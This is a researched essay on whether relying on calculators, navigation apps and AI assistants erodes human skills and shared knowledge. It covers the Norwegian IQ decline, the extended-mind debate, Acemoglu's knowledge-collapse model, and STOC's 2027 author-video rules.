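Bratsberg and Rogeberg concluded that the decline in Norwegian IQ scores must have come from something in the environment. They compared brothers with the same two parents and found that the trend between brothers matched the trend across the whole population. The comparison allowed for birth order, because younger brothers usually score a little lower, and for missing scores, which had become more common among men whose brothers scored poorly. Some researchers had suggested that less able parents were having more children, but that would lower the population's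 average without making younger brothers score lower than older ones. Bratsberg (2019), in *Norwegian IQ scores are falling*, says the study can't identify the environmental cause.

Tools remain a possible cause, because younger brothers grow up with newer tools than their older brothers did. *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries* reports that Norwegian scores in arithmetic and vocabulary began to fall sharply in the mid-1990s. One group of researchers attributed the fall in arithmetic to digital calculation and the fall in vocabulary to outdated test words. Not knowing an old-fashioned word doesn't make someone less intelligent. Another study suggested that what the tests measured had changed.

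A decline in arithmetic would also be the loss of a particular skill. *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* reports that abstract reasoning has improved between generations while rote calculation has declined. Average IQ can therefore fall even if people reason about unfamiliar problems as well as before.

### What the dates rule out

The Norwegian men took the test at 18 or 19, according to Conversable Economist (2019), an economics blog. So the men born in 1975 took it in about 1993 or 1994, and the youngest took it in about 2010. A tool that spread after those dates can't have caused the changes.

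| Tool | When it spread | Could it explain the Norwegian decline? |
|---|---|---|
| Pocket calculators | 1970s and 1980s | Possibly |
| Web search | From the late 1990s | It came too late to start the decline but could have added to it |
| Smartphone navigation | From the late 2000s | It came too late for nearly all these men |
| AI assistants | From late 2022 | No |

The spread of calculators matches the dates only loosely. They were already becoming common while men born in the late 1960s and early 1970s were at school, and scores were still rising across those birth years. Many other things changed in Norway over the same period, including schools, reading habits and entertainment, so even a closer match would be weak evidence that calculators were the cause.

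The dates of the other studies also limit what we can learn from them about AI. The German tests took place between 2011 and 2015, and Sato and colleagues' data end in 2019. Benge and Scullin's studies appeared between 2011 and 2024, too early to have followed people through years of using an AI assistant. The fall in IQ scores came before ChatGPT, so it can't be proof that ChatGPT is making people stupid, but these results don't show that AI is harmless either.

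### The study nobody has done

*A Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* shows that researchers rarely follow people for long. About three quarters of the 565 empirical papers it found on digital technology in general collected data only once. All 22 of its recent papers on AI did the same, although two also had parts that lasted some weeks. The reviewers looked only for research on harm, so they will have missed studies that found benefits. They say the lack of long studies of adults and professionals is among the biggest gaps.

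A better study could begin in a large organisation that is about to introduce an AI assistant. Researchers would test the staff without AI beforehand, then randomly choose which offices got the assistant first. Offices that waited a year or two would provide a comparison, much as Norwegian areas that extended schooling later did. Many people would use AI at home anyway, so the researchers would also need to record which tasks each person gave to AI and what they did with the time saved.

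Everyone would take unaided tests each year for at least five years. These would cover skills that the assistant had taken over, skills that it hadn't, and basic abilities. Researchers would pay well for correct answers on some of the tests, to check for a lack of effort. At the end, some people could practise without AI for a few weeks to see how quickly they recovered their skills.

The study would have to be large, because a small yearly loss is hard to detect. For two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is roughly:

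n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 − r²) / d²

Here d is the smallest difference worth detecting, in standard deviations, and r is the correlation between people's first and last scores. With the values 1.96 and 0.84, the study has an 80% chance of finding a real difference at the usual level of statistical significance. If AI users lost 0.02 standard deviations a year more than the others, the gap after five years would be 0.1 standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.8, the study would need about 565 people in each group at the end to detect that gap. If people dropped out at the same rate as in the German survey, which retested 61% of its original participants, the study would have to start with about 930 in each group. Randomising whole offices would require more people, because colleagues tend to resemble one another.

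Researchers have followed adults for longer than this. *Effect of retirement on cognitive function* (Xue, Cadar and colleagues, 2017) used tests of memory and abstract reasoning that 3,433 British civil servants had taken up to 14 years before and up to 14 years after they retired. In a similar study of AI use, the harder part may be finding people to test before they start using AI, since more than a billion people already do.

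## Does the loss matter if the tool is always available?

Suppose a five-year study found that office workers with an AI assistant were better than ever at analysis when they used it, but had become worse without it. Their employer might reasonably ask why the decline matters, since they have the assistant every working day. Transformer's *No, ChatGPT isn't 'making us stupid'* makes this case for navigation. If directions are always available and rarely wrong, people reach the office whether they rely on the hippocampus or a phone.

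Giving up a skill also saves the effort of learning it and keeping it up. The philosopher Alfred North Whitehead argued in 1911 that civilisation advances as people become able to do a greater number of important things without thinking about them. Kallel and El Louadi (2026) similarly argue in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* that calculators raised what people expect from mathematicians. This argument works only if people spend the time they save on something at least as valuable, and Kallel and El Louadi leave open whether they will do so with AI.

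### Otto's notebook

Some philosophers deny that people lose anything when they move a memory into a reliable tool. In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) imagine two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street and sets off. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes useful information in a notebook, so he looks up the address and sets off too. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, just as Inga did before she recalled it, and that the notebook is therefore part of his mind.

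They don't think that every book or website a person consults is part of her mind. Otto's notebook qualifies because:

- he always has it with him and regularly uses it;
- he can find what he needs easily;
- he trusts what it says without checking;
- he wrote the information down because he had already accepted it.

An AI assistant on a phone mostly meets Clark and Chalmers's first two conditions for counting as part of someone's mind, since it is usually at hand and easy to consult. Many people also meet the third, automatically accepting what the tool tells them, judging by how often Shaw and Nave's participants accepted a chatbot's wrong answers. But an assistant often gives people answers they have never seen before, so it fails the fourth condition, that they have consciously endorsed the information in the past. Clark and Chalmers were less sure that this condition was necessary. The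 third condition is awkward because it implies that the less someone checks a tool, the closer it comes to being part of her mind.

Clark applied the idea to AI in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), where he argues that people by nature build "hybrid thinking systems" and should judge the threats and promises of AI with that in mind. New Scientist reports that he also worries about how vulnerable people would be if AI services became unavailable.

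The best-known objection comes from Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, who argue that Clark and Chalmers confuse what affects thinking with what is part of it. A mathematician may need a pencil to solve a problem, but that doesn't mean the pencil is thinking. Clark replies that no single neuron thinks either. He argues that something counts as part of thinking because of its role in the whole system, and that the notebook has the same role that memory has for Inga.

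In practice, whether Otto should worry depends on how likely he is to lose the notebook and how much harm that would do, and neither side's answer settles this. Losing the notebook is like a brain injury if it is part of his mind, but even if it is only a tool, he can't find the museum without it.

### Tools fail, and companies withdraw them

The simplest reason to keep an unaided skill is that the tool may not be there. Batteries run out, storms cut the power, and companies discontinue products. The accountants whose firm withdrew their software had to relearn work the software had done for years. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars in the late 1990s, then resumed in 2015, partly because an enemy might disable satellite navigation.

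The best backup for a tool is often another tool. Buying a spare phone charger takes a driver less effort than keeping up her map reading, and a firm can pay for two AI assistants from different companies. A few specialists can also keep up a skill for everyone else, as mechanics do for drivers. Sometimes no amount of unaided skill would help. If a bank's computers failed for an afternoon, even clerks who were brilliant at mental arithmetic couldn't replace them.

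These replies are convincing when one device fails, but weaker when the backup depends on the same thing as the original, as when two assistants run in the same data centre.

### Someone has to notice mistakes

People can tell when a tool stops working, but someone has to notice when it gives a wrong answer. Riva and colleagues point out that people can perform better with AI while becoming less able to supervise it. The plant operators Bainbridge described had the same difficulty with much simpler machines.

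Supervision doesn't always help, though. Riva and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to help when people alone were better than the AI. If the AI is better, a person's corrections may add more errors than they remove.

A second program may then be a better checker than a person. Proof-checking software, for example, checks every line of a formal mathematical proof without the lapses that fatigue causes in people. People can also often judge work they couldn't have produced, as when they read characters they can't write.

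But a proof checker can't check whether a theorem is the one people wanted, and most decisions at work have no equivalent of a proof checker. Someone still has to know enough about the goal to notice when a good answer addresses the wrong question. This is a strong reason to keep knowledge and judgement, but a weaker reason to keep doing every step by hand.

### Some skills lead to others

A skill that adults rarely use may still be worth learning because it helps them learn other skills. Pupils who know their multiplication facts find fractions easier, and pupils who can handle fractions find algebra easier. Similarly, junior workers learn by doing simple tasks alongside experts. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) describes an economic model by Ide (2025) in which firms automate entry-level tasks. In the model, novices then pick up less of the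 experts' unwritten knowledge, which can slow long-run growth.

The reply is that people are often wrong about which steps are necessary. Many children in the English calculator project, for example, moved ahead without lessons in the standard written methods. Most programmers never learn the machine code that their programs become. Exercises designed for teaching may also work better than routine tasks that taught people something by chance.

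So nobody can say in general which steps beginners can skip. The trial with patent lawyers might have helped, but it included too few juniors. A firm that automates its junior work before finding another way to train people may not discover its mistake until it needs new experts ten years later.

### Could shared knowledge run down?

Even if each person gains from relying on AI, people as a group could lose. Suppose a programmer spends a day tracking down a rare bug in her own program. If she posts the solution on Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site, most of the benefit goes to strangers. If an AI assistant fixes the bug instead, she learns less and has nothing to post.

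Acemoglu and colleagues built a mathematical model of this problem. It has four main assumptions:

1. Good decisions need both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and specific knowledge, such as one patient's symptoms. Specific knowledge is worthless without general knowledge.
2. People gain both kinds when they make an effort to learn, but they decide how hard to try only for the sake of the specific kind. They ignore the benefit to everyone else.
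3. The world keeps changing, so general knowledge goes out of date unless people add to it.
4. AI gives people specific advice but adds nothing to general knowledge.

Better advice from AI makes learning less worthwhile, so people make less effort and the next generation inherits less general knowledge. With less general knowledge, specific knowledge is less useful, which gives that generation even less reason to learn. The stock of general knowledge changes like this:

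1 / next stock = 1 / (stock + contributions) + change in the world

In an example with invented numbers, a stock of 10 stays at 10 when contributions are 10 and the change is 0.05. If AI halved contributions to 5, the stock would fall to about 8.6 in the next generation and eventually settle near 7.8. In the full model it would fall further, because contributions shrink along with the stock.

Whether general knowledge disappears altogether depends on how sharply people cut their effort when the return to it falls, which economists call the elasticity of effort. Halving the return halves effort if the elasticity is 1, and cuts it to a sixteenth if the elasticity is 4. Below 4, more accurate AI reduces general knowledge, but some remains. Above 4, a community whose general knowledge falls below a tipping point gradually loses all of it, and if AI is accurate enough, every community does. Acemoglu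 and colleagues call this total loss "knowledge collapse". In their model, moderately accurate AI can leave people better off in the long run, while very accurate AI leaves them worse off.

Acemoglu and colleagues don't estimate the elasticity from data. Kallel and El Louadi expect it to vary widely, because doctors and lawyers have licences and reputations to protect and can't easily stop learning. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that in the model everyone in a generation is identical and the generations don't overlap, so there are no older people to pass on what they know.

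The first assumption is also too strong for some tools. A driver who knows nothing about a town can still follow an app's directions to the office, so specific advice is sometimes useful on its own.

The fourth is the most doubtful. Kallel and El Louadi point to AlphaFold, an AI system whose predictions of protein structures are now part of biologists' shared knowledge. AI could also help a programmer turn a private fix into public instructions that she would not otherwise have written. Acemoglu and colleagues considered both possibilities. If AI makes its own discoveries, general knowledge never falls to zero, though more accurate advice still reduces it. If AI also makes people's knowledge easier to pool, their main result holds only if this benefit doesn't grow too quickly.

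The evidence so far covers only part of the process. In the six months after ChatGPT's release, the number of questions on Stack Overflow fell by about a quarter relative to comparable sites. People may have stopped working problems out, or they may have worked them out in private chats instead. A better test, as Kallel and El Louadi suggest, is whether AI's advice eventually gets worse in fields where people have stopped sharing what they learn.

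Relying on a single source may also make people's learning worse. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models AI systems that learn from people and then inform them. In the model, replacing several specialised systems with one global system worsened learning on at least one subject.

According to Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), the first model implies that when collapse is possible, governments should temporarily ban AI that gives personal recommendations, then permanently limit its accuracy. Kallel and El Louadi doubt this could work, since no company wants to make its product worse. They prefer the model's other remedy, which is to improve how people collect and share what they know. That seems sensible whether or not the model is right about collapse.

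### Weaker people or people with less influence?

Some researchers who study catastrophic risks from AI fear a much larger loss, which Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika (2022) call enfeeblement in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*. They imagine organisations handing more and more control to AI to keep up with their competitors. In this scenario, displaced workers find it hard to return, people have little reason to learn skills, and humanity ends up dependent on machines.

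Enfeeblement could happen without any decline in basic abilities. People could have excellent working memories and still be unable to run a power grid because they had never learned how. Enfeeblement therefore requires never-skilling on a huge scale, along with institutions that no longer give people a reason to learn.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes an argument that depends little on lost ability. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and customers. If AI does most of the work, that reason weakens, and people could lose influence even if no AI ever rebels. An accountant who keeps all her skills still has little bargaining power if nobody needs accountants. Losing skills would make the problem worse, because people would find it harder to see what was going wrong or to take the work back. *Transformer*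 describes workers' loss of competence and control as an early sign of gradual disempowerment, but either could happen without the other.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of experts led by Yoshua Bengio, makes a more modest claim. It cites early evidence that relying on AI can weaken critical thinking and encourage automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Weaker critical thinking would be a change in people themselves, but the surveys on it mostly measured how people described their own habits. Automation bias can occur without such a change, because someone who is able to check an answer may not bother.

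### A conference that wants authors to understand their papers

Theoretical computer scientists already have to deal with people who can produce a result but not explain it. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in the field, has new rules for its June 2027 meeting. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problems or why they matter. The organisers worried that speakers would not be able to answer basic questions about their own work.

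Each paper therefore needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which at least one author appears and explains the paper. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* let authors use AI to prepare their slides but not to give the talk. The organisers treat a paper without a video as withdrawn. Reviewers don't have to watch the videos, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits. Nobody may author more than five submissions, and STOC's *Call for Papers* requires every listed author to be human.

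Authors may use AI for the research itself, so the organisers are trying to preserve understanding without giving up the tool. Their worry differs from the one in the knowledge-collapse model because here AI is adding to general knowledge, but the people who publish the results may not understand them.

The video is only a partial test. An author could rehearse an explanation that AI wrote for her, and nobody can interrupt a recording with a question. Explaining a proof is also easier than finding one, so a researcher could make a good video every year while becoming worse at doing research without AI.

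The organisers describe the rules as experiments, and it is too early to know whether they work. STOC received about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years, and the organisers expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027. It received 1,665, according to the public list, and might have received more without the limit of five.

### Which skills are worth keeping?

Nobody can keep every skill in practice. A rough test is to compare the cost of keeping one up with the harm it is likely to prevent:

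keep practising if (chance of needing the skill × harm from not having it) > cost of practice

Suppose a factory's control software has a 5% chance of failing each year, and the factory would lose $2 million if nobody could run it by hand. The expected loss is $100,000 a year, so it is worth paying $30,000 a year for drills that prevent it. If the factory could instead shut down safely while its staff relearned the job, at a cost of $200,000, the expected loss would fall to $10,000 a year and the drills would no longer be worth it.

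Relearning time matters because losing a skill is fairly safe if people can recover it before any harm is done. The table applies the test to a few cases, and its entries are rough judgements.

| Skill | Cost of failure | Chance of needing it unaided | Time to relearn | Keep practising? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPR | Someone may die | Low | Short, but the patient can't wait | Yes |
| Map reading, for a city driver | A late arrival | Low | Perhaps an afternoon | Probably not |
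| Map reading, for a mountain guide | Someone may die | Moderate | Too long in a storm | Yes |
| Writing rare Chinese characters | Some embarrassment | Low | A few minutes each | Only for pleasure |
| Choosing the right method for an analysis | A bad decision that nobody notices | High | Possibly months | Yes |

Quick relearning isn't always enough, as the last row shows. People start relearning a skill when they know something has gone wrong, but an AI assistant may give no sign that it has chosen the wrong method. An estimate of how likely someone is to need a skill should therefore include the times they need it to catch a mistake.

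The test also undercounts skills that benefit other people. A programmer who stops tracking down bugs may lose very little herself, but other people miss out on the solutions they would have read. A profession or a government may therefore have good reason to pay for practice that no individual would choose.

Age also matters. An adult who has forgotten long division can probably relearn it faster than her daughter can learn it, and the daughter may also need it for next year's maths. The mother can safely leave it to a calculator, but that doesn't mean her daughter should.
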